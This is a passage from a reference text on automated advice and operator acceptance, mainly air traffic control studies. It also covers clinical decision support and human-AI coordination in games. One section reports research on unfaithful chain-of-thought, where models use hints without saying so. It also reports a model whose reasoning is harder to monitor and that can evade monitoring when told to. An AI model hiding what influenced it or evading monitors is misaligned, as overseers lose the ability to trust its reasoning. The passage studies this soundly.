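The display may influence an operator's strategy, which so far has seemed fixed before she looks at the screen. Some evidence for this comes from an experiment with nine Swedish trainee controllers, which Westin and colleagues ran alongside their work on consistency. They compared two forms of the SSD. The heading band showed the forbidden headings only at the aircraft's present speed, and trainees had to scroll through other speeds in steps of 10 knots. The triangle view showed all speeds at once. Both gave access to the same information, but trainees using the heading band had to combine it in their heads.

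About two weeks after solving the conflict by hand, the trainees faced it again with advisories based on their own or a colleague's solutions, as in MUFASA. Each trainee saw both kinds of advisory with both displays.

The trainees clearly preferred the triangle view. In the questionnaire, they rated it better by 50.2% for how easy it was to understand the rationale behind a solution, and by 44% for how well it showed the available options. They also found it more cluttered, by 46.4%. The questionnaire only collected opinions, and nobody tested the trainees' understanding, for instance by asking them to predict the next advisory.

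The advisories also came from people's solutions, so there was no automated reasoning for trainees to understand. Trainees who reported understanding the rationale better can only have meant that they saw more clearly why the turn would work. Westin and colleagues also note that the triangles did not necessarily explain why the system suggested one solution over another. A display of constraints can therefore make people feel they understand a machine's reasoning even when it contains no information about that reasoning.

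This better understanding did not change how many advisories the trainees accepted. They accepted 26 of the 36, with no difference between the displays. They accepted 14 of the 18 based on their own solutions and 12 of the 18 based on a colleague's, a difference that could easily be chance. Acceptance is a poor measure of transparency, because transparency about a poor system should lower acceptance, as Chen and colleagues also stress. The trainees knew in advance that every advisory would solve the conflict, so there was no bad advice for the triangles to expose.

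In their own solutions, trainees changed aircraft speeds somewhat more often with the triangles, which makes sense because this display shows at a glance when a speed change would help. The evidence is thin. If the displays had no effect, a difference at least this large would still turn up about 7% of the time (p = .072), and most of the difference came from three trainees who often used speed changes. The median number of speed changes was 0.5 with either display. Trainees also inspected the SSD slightly less often with the triangles, a median of 33 times against 37, but this could be chance too. The peer-reviewed report of the study, *Automation Transparency and Personalized Decision Support* (2016), concludes that the trainees perceived and used the two displays differently.

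If the effect is real, it makes conformance harder to measure. Westin points out that the advisories came from solutions recorded with the heading band, so an advisory that matched a trainee's strategy with that display may no longer have matched it with the triangles. For example, a trainee who can see only headings might turn A by 11 degrees. Once the triangle shows her that a 5-degree turn and a small reduction in speed would also work, she may prefer that. A program trained on her old recordings would be copying a choice she made partly because of the old display.

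The same ambiguity arises in MAHALO. Its researchers used the SSD to explain the machine's advice, but controllers could also use it to find their own solutions or adjust the suggested one. If a controller rejects an advisory after looking at the diagram, she may have understood the machine's choice and disagreed with it, or she may have found a solution she liked better. The rejection looks the same in the log either way. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers would have to record her preferred solution with each display before showing her any advice.

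### When the explanation doesn't match the process

Words can convey what a picture of the traffic leaves out, including the reason for choosing one safe turn over another. But an explanation is useful only to the extent that it reflects how the decision was made. People's explanations of their own decisions are also unreliable. In Westin and colleagues' consistency study, none of the controllers named a solution that half of them had regularly used.

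Anthropic's 2025 paper *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* traced which internal components contributed when its model Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One path estimated roughly how large the sum would be, while another determined that it would end in 5 because the two numbers end in 6 and 9. Together they gave 95. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described the method children learn at school of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens.

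There is nothing mysterious about the mismatch. The model learned to add by becoming better at predicting correct sums, and it learned to explain addition from texts in which people explain it. Training did not require the two to agree. (The tracing method works on a simplified stand-in for the model, so the account of the two paths may itself be incomplete.)

The school method is still a good justification for the answer, because anyone can use it to check that 36 and 59 make 95. It is much less useful for predicting when the model will go wrong, because the model did not use it. The same applies to an advisory. At 40 miles out, "This turn keeps the aircraft more than 7 miles apart" would be true of either heading program, and it would help a controller decide whether to accept that turn. But if she took it as the program's rule, she would predict the first program's next advisory wrongly.

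Explanations after the fact are not the only kind. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, a text known as the chain of thought. The model has this text available when it produces its answer, so the steps can actually influence the result. Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it reflects what the answer depended on. A common test uses hints:

1. The model answers a multiple-choice question.
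2. It answers the same question again, now with a hint pointing to one of the options.
3. The researchers keep the cases in which the hinted version produces the hinted answer after the original did not.
4. They check whether the reasoning acknowledges the hint, often by asking another language model to judge.

Anthropic's researchers used this kind of test in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it acknowledged doing so 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek's R1 did so 39% of the time. Anyone relying on the written reasoning to learn what affected these answers would usually have missed the hint.

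Researchers disagree about whether such omissions make the reasoning unfaithful. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For example, a hint might decide a model's choice between two options that seemed almost equally good, and the text might then give the actual arguments for the chosen one. Models' answers also vary between runs, so some will change to the hinted option by chance, with no influence from the hint to report. Conversely, a model may mention a hint that had no effect on it.

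These objections make the percentages a less reliable measure of faithfulness, but they matter less to an operator who wants to know what would change the machine's answer. If removing a hint would change the answer and the text doesn't mention the hint, the text is incomplete for her purposes, even if the rest is accurate.

The percentages also depend on how the responses are judged. *Lie to Me* (2026) scored reasoning models' responses in two ways. A Claude Sonnet judge rated 69.7% of them faithful, while a method that combined keyword patterns with another language model rated 82.6% faithful. The two differed most, by 43 percentage points, on hints that tested sycophancy (a model's tendency to agree with the user). Both overall figures are far above Anthropic's from the year before, but this can't be read as progress, because changing the judging method alone moves the result by almost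 13 points.

*Lie to Me* also found that models acknowledged hints more often in their reasoning than in their answers to the user. The researchers measured this by searching for keywords, so they treat the size of the gap as only indicative. This finding has more practical importance for operators than the first, because an interface that shows only the answer may hide the one place where the model mentioned what influenced it.

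The newest evidence concerns whether people will be able to keep using this text. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and reported that its reasoning was harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitorability is how well a person or another program can detect worrying behaviour by reading the chain of thought. It is less demanding than faithfulness, because a monitor only needs enough relevant information to raise an alarm. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra has more control than Sol over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information there. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model's official documentation, which calls the decrease in monitorability "substantial" and reports it at most output lengths.

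OpenAI bases these findings largely on tests in which it instructed the model to evade monitoring, so they show what Astra can do when told to but give little evidence of how often it would do so in ordinary use. The company found no evidence that the model hides reasoning inside text that seems to be about something else. It also reports that Astra respects security boundaries better than Sol, and that in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour. The comparison of flags is harder to interpret if the system raising them relies on the chain of thought, since a model that reveals less could receive fewer flags without behaving better. OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to audit a model beyond reading its reasoning.

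Part of the concern is about how future models will be built. Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass the network's internal state through the same layers repeatedly so that it can do more computation between one written word and the next. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) they feared that other companies would copy this design and take it further, until people could not follow models' reasoning steps at all. They were not necessarily alarmed because the design had made Astra's own reasoning harder to follow. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the forecasting organisation AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability.

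## How operators respond to solutions unlike their own

An operator who understands how a machine's solution differs from hers must still decide whether to accept it. Two European projects, MUFASA and MAHALO, gave air traffic controllers this choice and measured how often they accepted the advice. A high acceptance rate doesn't necessarily mean good judgement, because accepting more advice improves a controller's decisions only if the advice is better than what she would have done without it.

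### Advice from a disguised replay

MUFASA's main trial, which Westin describes in his thesis, involved 16 controllers from the Shannon control centre in Ireland. Twelve handled en-route traffic, three were finishing their en-route training, and one worked in a tower. They were fairly new to the job, with 2.5 years of experience on average. The trial took four weeks:

1. In the first week, each controller solved 16 two-minute traffic scenarios by hand. There were really only four scenarios, which the researchers had rotated to different angles and given new place names. Each contained one conflict that the researchers had designed.
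2. Over the next two weeks, the researchers turned the recorded solutions into advisories. Each controller would get eight based on her own solutions (conformal) and eight based on a colleague's (nonconformal). The colleague's solution had to work, and it had to differ from hers in the aircraft it moved, the type of instruction or the direction of the change.
3. In the final week, the controllers went through the scenarios again with what they thought was an automated aid. It beeped, drew a new heading or speed on the SSD, and waited for them to accept or reject it.

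The disguise worked. In interviews afterwards, the controllers said they had not recognised any advisory as their own earlier solution.

| | Controller's own solution | Colleague's solution |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 75.0% | 56.6% |
| Average response time | 4.9 seconds | 5.9 seconds |
| Average time when accepting | 4.4 seconds | 5.0 seconds |
| Average time when rejecting | 6.0 seconds | 7.2 seconds |

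Controllers also said they agreed more with the advisories based on their own solutions. These differences are unlikely to be due to chance (p = .005 for acceptance and .007 for response time). Controllers accepted 337 of 512 advisories overall. The figure of 512 seems inconsistent with the procedure, since 16 runs for each of 16 controllers would make 256. But the statistical tests compare each controller's responses with that same controller's other responses, so the sample size is 16 people whichever count is right.

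Every advisory solved its conflict, and the researchers had told the controllers so. The 18-point gap in acceptance therefore can't mean that controllers judged conformal advice better. A controller who rejected a colleague's turn and made her own ended up with the same two aircraft safely apart. What she gained from conformal advice was about a second per decision, and often the effort of working out another solution. (The simulator ran at four times normal speed, so a second at the screen was four seconds of flight.)

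An acceptance rate would be a poor measure of judgement even if some advice had been bad. Suppose a controller gets 100 advisories, 75 good and 25 dangerous. If she accepts only the 75 good ones, her acceptance rate is 75%. A colleague who accepts all 25 dangerous ones and 50 of the good ones has the same rate.

In MUFASA, acceptance rose for reasons unrelated to the quality of the advice. Controllers accepted 74.6% of advisories when the sector was busy, with roughly 8 to 14 aircraft, and 57.0% when it had 3 to 8. This effect is nearly as large as the effect of conformance. Westin suspects that controllers under time pressure did not evaluate the advice fully, and several said that in heavy traffic they had felt driven by the display and cut their own assessment short. It is also possible that controllers with only a few aircraft had time to do things their own way, and the researchers had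 encouraged them to look for solutions they preferred.

I would be more confident that resemblance caused the difference in acceptance if the two kinds of advisory had been equally good.

Westin acknowledges that the geometry of MUFASA's conflicts arguably made some solutions better than others. Most controllers also favoured the same arrangement of the two aircraft. This matters because of how the researchers had to choose the nonconformal advice.

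Suppose that 12 of the 16 controllers solve a conflict by turning aircraft A and the other four by turning B. The nonconformal advisory is then to turn B for the 12 and to turn A for the four. Suppose also that everyone would accept a turn of A 80% of the time and a turn of B 50% of the time, however they had solved the conflict themselves. They would accept 72.5% of the conformal advisories and 57.5% of the nonconformal ones. That is close to MUFASA's result, although nobody in the example cares whether a solution is their own. The figures are invented and don't show that this happened. Researchers could check by comparing how often controllers accepted the same advisory when it was conformal for them and when it was not.

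### Why controllers rejected their own solutions

Controllers rejected a quarter (64 of 256) of the advisories that were based on their own solutions. Westin thought this result stood out most, and he and his colleagues ran follow-up studies to explain it. They considered whether controllers were inconsistent, whether the researchers had captured the wrong feature of the controllers' solutions, and whether controllers were suspicious of machines.

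Either inconsistency or a wrong definition would mean that the "conformal" advisory is not what the controller wants today. Suppose controllers accept every replay that matches their present preference and 56.6% of those that don't, the rate at which they accepted a colleague's solution. An overall acceptance rate of 75% would then mean that only about 42% of the replays matched. If controllers accept just 80% of the matching replays, that share rises to about 79%. So either most of the replays did not match, or controllers also rejected some advice they agreed with.

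The consistency study gives some support to both possibilities. Since participants mostly repeated their broad choices, most replays should have matched in outline. But participants varied the exact heading, and MUFASA gave them no way to adjust it, so a controller who liked the plan but wanted another 5 degrees had to reject the advisory and enter her own instruction. Some of the 64 rejections may therefore have been about a few degrees of heading rather than strategy.

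MUFASA's conformal advisories mixed exact copies with patterns averaged over several solutions, according to Westin and colleagues. Their later study with trainees used only averaged patterns, which should have removed some of the chance variation in a single run. The trainees still rejected four of their own 18 solutions, but the sample is too small to show whether averaging helped.

The response times are ambiguous too. Westin expected controllers to reject the strangest solutions fastest, but they took longer to reject a colleague's solution than their own. He suggests that the rejected replays of their own solutions were poorer matches than colleagues' solutions were on average, perhaps because the controllers had since learned a better way and remembered their first attempts as bad ones. A simpler explanation is that an unfamiliar solution takes longer to check. This would also explain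 why controllers took longer to accept a colleague's solution.

Suspicion of machines could explain why controllers rejected some of their own solutions, but it does not easily explain the gap in acceptance between the two kinds of advice. Controllers thought all the advice came from automation, so suspicion should have lowered acceptance of both kinds. To test for such suspicion, Westin and colleagues told five experienced Swedish controllers that some advisories came from another air traffic controller and others from automation, and the dialogue box repeated the stated source. For each stated source, the controllers got one advisory based on their own solution and one based on a colleague's.

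The controllers accepted 19 of the 20 solutions. The one they rejected was a controller's own solution labelled as automation's. That fits a bias against machines, but a single rejection is not evidence of one. When people accept nearly everything, neither the label nor conformance can make much difference to the acceptance rate.

The five controllers may have had little to compare the advice with, because it appeared 20 seconds into the scenario, and in the earlier manual session they had taken 53 seconds on average to act on the same conflict. The researchers chose this timing so that controllers would question the advice instead of a decision they had already made. Two of the five said they had accepted advisories they disagreed with. One participant explained, "Had no reason to distrust them." This was reasonable in a simulation where all the advice was safe. But earlier research that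 Westin reviews suggests that people lose trust in a machine more sharply than in a person after a mistake, and the advice in this study contained no mistakes.

In the questionnaires, controllers compared the two sources by marking a line between "human" and "automation". The sources' solutions were identical, but controllers rated them differently. On similarity to their own solutions, their average mark was 19% towards the human. They also rated the human's advice as slightly safer and more efficient, and the automation as riskier by 10.8%. Two of the five controllers gave neutral answers throughout, so the differences reflect only three people's opinions. If the result holds up in a larger group, it would mean that how similar a solution looks depends partly on who the operator thinks produced it, which complicates the idea of conformance.

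### Personal, group and optimised advice

MAHALO replaced the replays with three models and varied how much the display showed about each advisory. In the main report, Westin and colleagues describe trials with 34 working controllers, but they had to discard the data from two, leaving 18 in Italy and 14 in Sweden. Those in Italy averaged 21.3 years of experience and those in Sweden 16.5, much more than MUFASA's controllers.

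Each controller first solved 36 conflicts by hand, with six scenarios shown six times each. Four to six weeks later, they returned for 18 runs with advisories, using only two of the scenarios. The aircraft converged at 68 degrees in conflict A and 134 degrees in conflict B. Each conflict appeared nine times, once for every combination of three kinds of advice and three displays.

The personal advisory was based on each controller's own solutions. The group advisory came from a neural network trained on the solutions of many controllers. The optimised advisory came from an algorithm designed to keep aircraft apart with as little deviation from their routes as possible, regardless of controllers' preferences. The simplest display showed only a line for the new heading, the next added the solution space diagram (SSD), and the most detailed also stated the advisory's target closest point of approach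 (CPA) in words.

Controllers could accept an advisory, change the heading slightly, turn the aircraft the other way or change its altitude. The Swedish controllers could also reject the advisory and work with the other aircraft. After responding, they rated how much they agreed with the advisory, how similar it was to their own solution and how well they understood it.

| Trial | CPA the optimised advisory aimed for | Advice with higher agreement | Average change controllers made to the advised separation |
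|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, conflict A | 6.6 miles | Optimised, over personal and group | Personal 1.62 miles, group 1.52, optimised 0.54 |
| Italy, conflict B | 7.7 miles | No overall difference | No significant difference |
| Sweden, conflict A | 10.7 miles | Personal and optimised, over group | Personal 0.70 miles, group 1.45, optimised 2.02 |
| Sweden, conflict B | 10.5 miles | Personal and group, over optimised | Largest for optimised |

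The Swedish results for conflict B resemble MUFASA's, with controllers preferring advice modelled on human solutions. In the Italian results for conflict A, controllers preferred the optimised advice. They also consistently rated it as more similar to their own solution than the personal advisory, which is hard to reconcile with the personal advisory having been based on their own solutions.

The most likely reason is that the researchers had too little data to build the personal models from. They had only six solutions per controller for each conflict, too few for machine learning, so they derived the models by looking for consistent patterns. A few controllers did almost the same thing every time, but most varied which aircraft they moved, the direction of the turn or the separation they achieved. CORDIS's *Modern ATM via Human/Automation Learning Optimisation*, a summary of the project,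 adds that the advisories moved only one aircraft, while some controllers solved conflicts by turning both slightly. The advisories could not have fully matched those controllers' solutions, however accurate the models were.

The optimised advice also differed between the two countries, because the researchers had given the algorithm different options. In Italy, the advice came 20 seconds into the scenario and was to turn the aircraft by about 15 degrees, with a target separation of 6.6 or 7.7 miles. In Sweden, it came after 96 to 114 seconds, with a target of more than 10 miles, over twice the required separation. In the right-angle conflict from the start of this reference, with both aircraft 40 miles from the crossing point, raising the target from 6.6 to 10.5 miles would increase the turn from 13 to 21 degrees and make the detour about two and a half times as long. A controller could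 therefore like the Italian advice and dislike the Swedish advice without being inconsistent.

The reversal between sites is weaker evidence of national preferences than it seems. It may mostly reflect that controllers care about margins and timing, and "optimised" describes neither well. The models also worked independently of one another, so for some controllers two supposedly different advisories were nearly the same. MUFASA, by contrast, ensured that the two kinds of advice differed.

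Westin and colleagues conclude that personalisation helps make an advisory system more acceptable. Their agreement ratings from Sweden give this some support, since ratings were higher for personal advisories than for group ones in conflict A, and than for optimised ones in conflict B. The evidence on acceptance itself is weaker. The researchers tested all nine combinations of advice and display together and found differences in acceptance in three of the four trials. They then compared the kinds of advice pair by pair, using a stricter threshold to allow for the number of comparisons, and two differences passed. Both were between optimised and group advice, in opposite directions, so neither favoured personal advice.

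MUFASA's gain in speed was also only partly replicated. Controllers responded faster to personal advisories in one of the four trials, and only compared with group advisories. CORDIS's summary, that conformance had an effect "but not in a uniform direction", is fairer.

### When more information lowers agreement

The researchers had expected controllers to respond more favourably as the display showed more, but they found no significant main effect of transparency on any measure. Responses tended to be slightly less favourable when the display showed more. In the Italian trial of conflict B, agreement with the group advisories rose as the display showed more, while agreement with the personal and optimised ones fell.

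The researchers split the controllers at each site by whether the separation they had typically left when working by hand was closer to the optimised advisory's target or farther from it. This gave groups of nine in Italy and seven in Sweden. When the display showed more, the closer group generally responded to the optimised advice as well or better, and the farther group generally responded worse, with some exceptions in the Swedish trial of conflict B.

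In the Italian trial of conflict B, when the fullest display showed the target, the typical controller in the closer group left the advised separation unchanged, while the typical controller in the farther group changed it by 2.57 miles. In the Italian trial of conflict A, the farther group agreed with the optimised advice more than the closer group did when the screen showed only a line. With the fullest display, the closer group agreed more, although this second difference could be chance (p = .094).

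Westin and colleagues think that the extra information let controllers see an existing disagreement. For example, a line pointing 15 degrees to the right may look fine to a controller who likes to leave 10 miles between aircraft, because she can't easily read the eventual distance from it. When the screen shows a target separation of 6.6 miles, she can compare it with her own habit and change the heading. Cocchioni and colleagues likewise warn in their guidelines that transparency may lower acceptance by revealing how differently the system and the operator solve problems.

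The statistical support is moderate. Seven measures, three displays and two conflicts at two sites give 84 possible comparisons between the groups, of which about four would look significant by chance. The paper reports 11, and ten of them favour the closer group. Six of the 11 occur with the fullest display, where chance would produce one or two. Both counts are higher than chance would normally produce, but the measures overlap, since a controller who dislikes an advisory will probably rate it low on several scales.

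There are two reasons for caution. The researchers compared the groups separately for each display, but a difference that is significant with only one display is not necessarily larger with that display. The groups are also rather artificial, since in the Italian trial of conflict B a controller less than 1.0 mile from the target counted as close and a controller more than 1.1 miles away counted as far. A larger study could treat distance as continuous and test directly whether it matters more when the display states the target.

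Even if this reading is right, the controllers were detecting a difference in taste rather than an error, because the optimised advice aimed for more than the required 5 miles in every trial. Changing the advice was not necessarily a mistake either. In the Swedish trial of conflict B, both groups reduced the separation when the fullest display showed them the target, the farther group by a median of 3.24 miles. Subtracting that from the 10.5-mile target leaves about 7.3 miles, which is still safe and should mean a shorter detour. A controller who accepted the "optimal" advice less readily may therefore have produced a better solution, as measured by extra distance.

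Cocchioni and colleagues draw a bolder conclusion from MAHALO. They say the results suggest that operators benefit most from highly personalised advice with little transparency, which they nickname "Confusing AI", because an operator needs no explanation as long as the system does the right thing. The experiment does not support so strong a conclusion, since personalised advice did not consistently do better. More importantly, the trial was built around advice that would keep the aircraft apart, so it could not measure what an operator loses when she can't see why the advice is wrong.

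The guidelines are more careful elsewhere. They recommend against making imitation the main goal, and say that a system that departs from an operator's preference should be able to explain why its solution is better. None of MAHALO's displays gave that explanation. Learning only that the system aims for 10.5 miles doesn't help a controller resolve the disagreement.

Showing a controller a solution that differs from her own also adds to her work. CORDIS points out that without an advisory she only has to find a solution, whereas with one she also has to process the advisory and compare it with her own solution. The advisory may also influence what she does by giving her a reference point before she has looked at the traffic herself. In the Italian trial of conflict B, controllers reported higher workload as the advice became less personal, although no two advisory types differed significantly.

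### Treatment advice in intensive care

Doctors who treat sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, have to decide how much fluid to give and whether to add drugs that raise blood pressure. Doctors make these decisions in widely different ways. As in the right-angle conflict, a recommendation can differ from a doctor's plan without either being clearly wrong.

Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023), in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, studied how 24 intensive-care clinicians responded to AI recommendations for treating sepsis. Explanations generally increased the clinicians' confidence in the AI. Clinicians sometimes ignored a recommendation or trusted it entirely, but they also often followed one part and rejected or delayed another, which the researchers call negotiation. For instance, a doctor might give the recommended fluid but wait to see its effect before starting the recommended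 drug.

This resembles the nudging in MAHALO, and it suggests that MUFASA's two buttons failed to record a good deal of partial agreement. With only two options, a doctor who takes half of a recommendation has to be counted as either accepting or rejecting it, and that choice could change the acceptance rate considerably. The study had 24 participants, so it is better evidence of which kinds of response occur than of how common each is.

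In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) measured how much AI suggestions influence doctors' prescriptions. They asked 86 intensive-care doctors to prescribe doses of two drugs for 16 patient cases each. Depending on the case, a doctor saw no extra information, the doses other doctors had prescribed, an AI suggestion, or an AI suggestion with a simple explanation of which patient features had mattered most.

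Asking doctors for a dose avoids the problem of partial acceptance, because they can move part of the way towards a suggestion. The AI's suggestions significantly influenced the doctors' prescriptions, but seeing their peers' doses had no significant effect. This is some evidence against a general suspicion of machines, and it comes from a much larger group than the five controllers in the source study. However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of the source, because a record of several colleagues' doses is a different kind of information from a single recommendation.

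Adding the explanation did not increase the AI's influence. Doctors' ratings of how useful the explanations were also did not predict whether the explanations had affected their prescriptions. People can sincerely report that a display helped them when they would have made the same decisions without it, which is a reason to be wary of the ratings in the air traffic studies, including the trainees' strong preference for the fuller version of the SSD.

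Neither the doctors' willingness to move towards the AI's dose nor MUFASA's acceptance rate measures good judgement. Moving towards the AI's dose would have helped the patient if that dose was better than the doctor's first choice, and harmed the patient if it was worse. In sepsis it is often difficult to tell which dose was better, because patients can do badly even after the best available treatment.

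## Bringing the two strategies closer together

Designers can try to narrow the gap between an operator's strategy and a machine's by changing how the machine works, what the operator expects of it, or how she works herself. However, a machine that imitates people may miss better solutions, explanations take up the operator's attention, and training takes her away from the job.

### Imitating one controller

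MUFASA's disguised replays worked only because each controller had already solved the same conflict. A real tool would have to predict how a controller would handle traffic she has not yet seen. *Building Strategic Conformal Automation for Air Traffic Control Using Machine Learning* (2018) reported that a program could learn an operator's strategy from demonstrations and apply it to similar conflicts. Van Rooijen, Ellerbroek and colleagues (2020) ran a test with more realistic traffic, described in *Toward individual-sensitive automation for air traffic control using convolutional neural networks*.

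Their 12 participants were university staff and students, the most experienced of whom had taken a five-day course in air traffic control. Each completed four 20-minute runs with ten crossing conflicts per run. Whenever a participant gave an instruction, the simulator saved it with a picture of that aircraft's Solution Space Diagram (SSD). For each participant, the researchers then trained three convolutional neural networks, which are programs that learn to recognise patterns in images. One network used the picture to predict whether the participant would change the aircraft's heading, change its speed or send it straight to a waypoint. The others predicted the direction of the change and its rough size. The researchers trained the networks on the first three runs and tested them on the fourth.

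They scored the predictions with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect predictions and about 0 for guesses. Plain accuracy would have been misleading. If a participant changes the heading in 95% of conflicts, a program that always predicts a heading change is 95% accurate but never predicts her other choices. The average coefficient was 0.76 for direction, 0.64 for size and 0.52 for the type of instruction.

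The networks predicted consistent participants better (r = 0.75). But van Rooijen and colleagues measured consistency in type and direction by how often a participant made their most common choice. Someone who always turns slow aircraft right and fast ones left follows a strict rule but would count as inconsistent if both kinds were equally common. The correlation may arise partly because people with less varied habits are easier to predict.

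Personal networks also did better than general ones trained on a mixture of everyone's solutions, but only by 0.08 on average. The advantage was 0.20 for one participant, while two participants' networks did about as well as the general ones or worse. Each general network learned from only as many examples as a personal one, which is a fair way to test whether people differ but favours personalisation. A designer could train the general network on all 12 people's data, and the 0.08 gap might well disappear. The fourth run repeated a traffic scenario from one of the first three, so the results are weak evidence of how the networks would handle new traffic.

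Some participants planned several steps ahead. To solve a nearby conflict, they would steer an aircraft into the forbidden zone of a distant one, intending to turn it again later. A picture of a single moment doesn't show that plan, so a network can't distinguish the maneuver from carelessness.

MAHALO had too little data for its personal models, although the 720 solutions pooled from the Italian trial were enough for a group model, according to Westin and colleagues. Working controllers have little time to supply more data. Even a perfect personal model would only offer a controller her own solutions, including her mistakes.

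### Staying close to human play

A designer might prefer a program that usually does what people do but departs from it when the gain is large enough. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, give a precise way to set that balance. Their method works with policies. A policy gives the probability of each action in a given situation. One policy, τ, imitates people, and the program looks for a new policy, π, that maximises:

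expected reward − λ × D(π‖τ)

D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the new policy has moved from the human one:

D(π‖τ) = sum over all actions a of π(a) × ln[π(a) / τ(a)]

It is zero when the two policies are identical, and it grows as the new policy favours actions that people rarely take. A larger λ penalises moving away from the human policy more strongly. For a single decision, the best policy gives each action a probability proportional to τ(a) × e^(reward/λ), so it starts from human habits and gives more weight to actions with higher rewards.

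Take the right-angle conflict again, with both aircraft 40 miles from the crossing point. Suppose a controller turns one aircraft 90% of the time and both aircraft 10% of the time. Turning one costs 1.3 extra miles and turning both costs 0.6. If the reward is the extra distance with a minus sign, the calculation gives:

| λ | Chance that the program turns both aircraft | Average extra distance | KL divergence from the controller |
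|---|---|---|---|
| Very large | 10% | 1.23 miles | 0 |
| 1 | 18% | 1.17 miles | 0.03 |
| 0.3 | 53% | 0.93 miles | 0.59 |
| 0.1 | 99% | 0.61 miles | 2.24 |
| Close to zero | 100% | 0.60 miles | 2.30 |

With a large λ, the program copies the controller, and with a small one it ignores her habits and saves distance. At λ = 0.3, copying her exactly scores −1.23. Always turning both aircraft scores −1.29, which is −0.60 minus a penalty of 0.69. The mixture in the table scores −1.10, better than either.

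A mixture would be strange for an adviser, though, because the program would in effect choose at random between two quite different solutions. If it instead always recommends its most likely action, it departs from the controller's nine-to-one habit only when the saving is more than λ × ln 9, or about 2.2λ. Here the saving is 0.7 miles, so it does so only if λ is below about 0.32. Someone therefore has to set λ by deciding how many miles a solution must save to justify surprising the controller. The same value of λ means something different when the reward is in minutes or points.

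The formula also can't produce an action that people never take, because the action's probability under τ is zero and no reward can raise it. A program that starts from an imitation of one controller can make her rare choices more common, but it can't show her a solution that she never uses.

Jacob and colleagues found that a game-playing program can become stronger and more humanlike at the same time. They started with Maia, a chess program trained to imitate online players of a particular rating. The version for players rated around 1900 predicted 53.2% of their moves. When the researchers added a search that looked ahead while staying close to Maia's choices, accuracy rose to 54.3%. In the board game Go, the same change raised accuracy from 57.8% to 58.5%. These gains are small, but with suitable settings the searching programs also won more than 85% of their games against the pure imitators.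 When the search was allowed to stray too far from human play, accuracy fell to 52.4% in chess and 57.1% in Go.

Adding some search probably helps because strong players look ahead and a pure imitator does not. In chess, the benefit was indeed larger for higher-rated players. In a version of the board game Diplomacy without messages between players, a program with λ = 0.1 predicted human moves about as well as the imitator did and scored 1.4 times as much.

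The people in these results supplied the training games and the moves to predict, and none of them played with the programs. The programs also imitate a group, such as everyone within a range of chess ratings, so they can still fail to match the individual using them, as with EUROCONTROL's ranked lists of solutions.

### When both partners act

A controller can reject an advisory she dislikes, but when a person and a machine act at the same time, a mismatch damages the result before anyone can object. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, explain why programs that beat champions can make poor partners. A program can safely expect perfect play from an opponent, because any mistake helps the program. In their example, the program chooses a move expecting 3 points and gets 7 when the opponent makes a mistake. When it shares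 the score with a partner, the program chooses a move that would bring 8 points if the partner responded perfectly, but gets 1 when the partner doesn't.

They tested this in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait, and serve the soup. One agent had learned by playing with copies of itself, known as self-play. Another had learned within a population of agents. To train the third, the researchers recorded pairs of people playing, trained a program to imitate them, and let the agent practise with that program. They then recruited 60 people online and paired each with one of the three agents in five kitchens.

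The agent that had practised with the imitation scored higher than the other two in three kitchens and about as well as the better of them in the remaining two. Overall, its advantage was unlikely to be due to chance (p = .01 against self-play). In one kitchen, the self-play agent used only the upper pot and waited for its soup while its human partner filled the lower one. In a second kitchen, agents of both other kinds moved as if everyone would walk round in the same direction, and they kept bumping into people until the people gave way.

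The successful agent had learned to respond to a person rather than play like one, and in simulation it outscored the imitation of a human player it had practised with. Conformance is therefore only one way to work well with a partner. A machine can also use its own strategy if it can predict fairly well what its partner will do next.

Another possibility is that the imitation was erratic, so the agent learned to cope with a wider range of situations. Carroll and colleagues think this unlikely, because the population agents should also have been robust but still had trouble. Later work suggests that varied practice partners do help, if they vary in the right ways. In *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), 25 people played with four agents, and in one kitchen an agent trained for a range of conventions scored above the average for an expert human partner (p = .045). *Learning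 Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a failure by an agent whose practice partners had played in different ways but had all pursued the highest score. When a player wanted to make tomato soup, the agent added onions and produced a worthless mixture.

In the card game Hanabi, the mismatch is mostly in what players take hints to mean. Players build five piles of cards together, for a maximum of 25 points, but each sees the partner's hand and not their own. They can tell each other about cards only by giving a limited number of hints, each naming a colour or a number. Agents that train together invent private codes. Carroll and colleagues mention some that used the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that the newest card was safe to play, a meaning that a person would be unlikely to guess. *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019) found that agents from separate training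 runs scored only slightly above zero when they played together.

*Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2021) collects average scores from earlier studies. Those studies used different conditions, so small differences between the scores mean little.

| Agent | With a copy of itself | With other AI agents | With people |
|---|---|---|---|
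| SAD (learned, 2019) | 24.0 | 3.0 | Not reported |
| SAD with an extra training task (learned, 2019) | 24.0 | 21.1 | 9.2 |
| Other-Play (learned, 2020) | 24.1 | 22.5 | 15.8 |
| Intentional AI (rule-based, 2017) | 12.6 | 13.8 | 15.0 |

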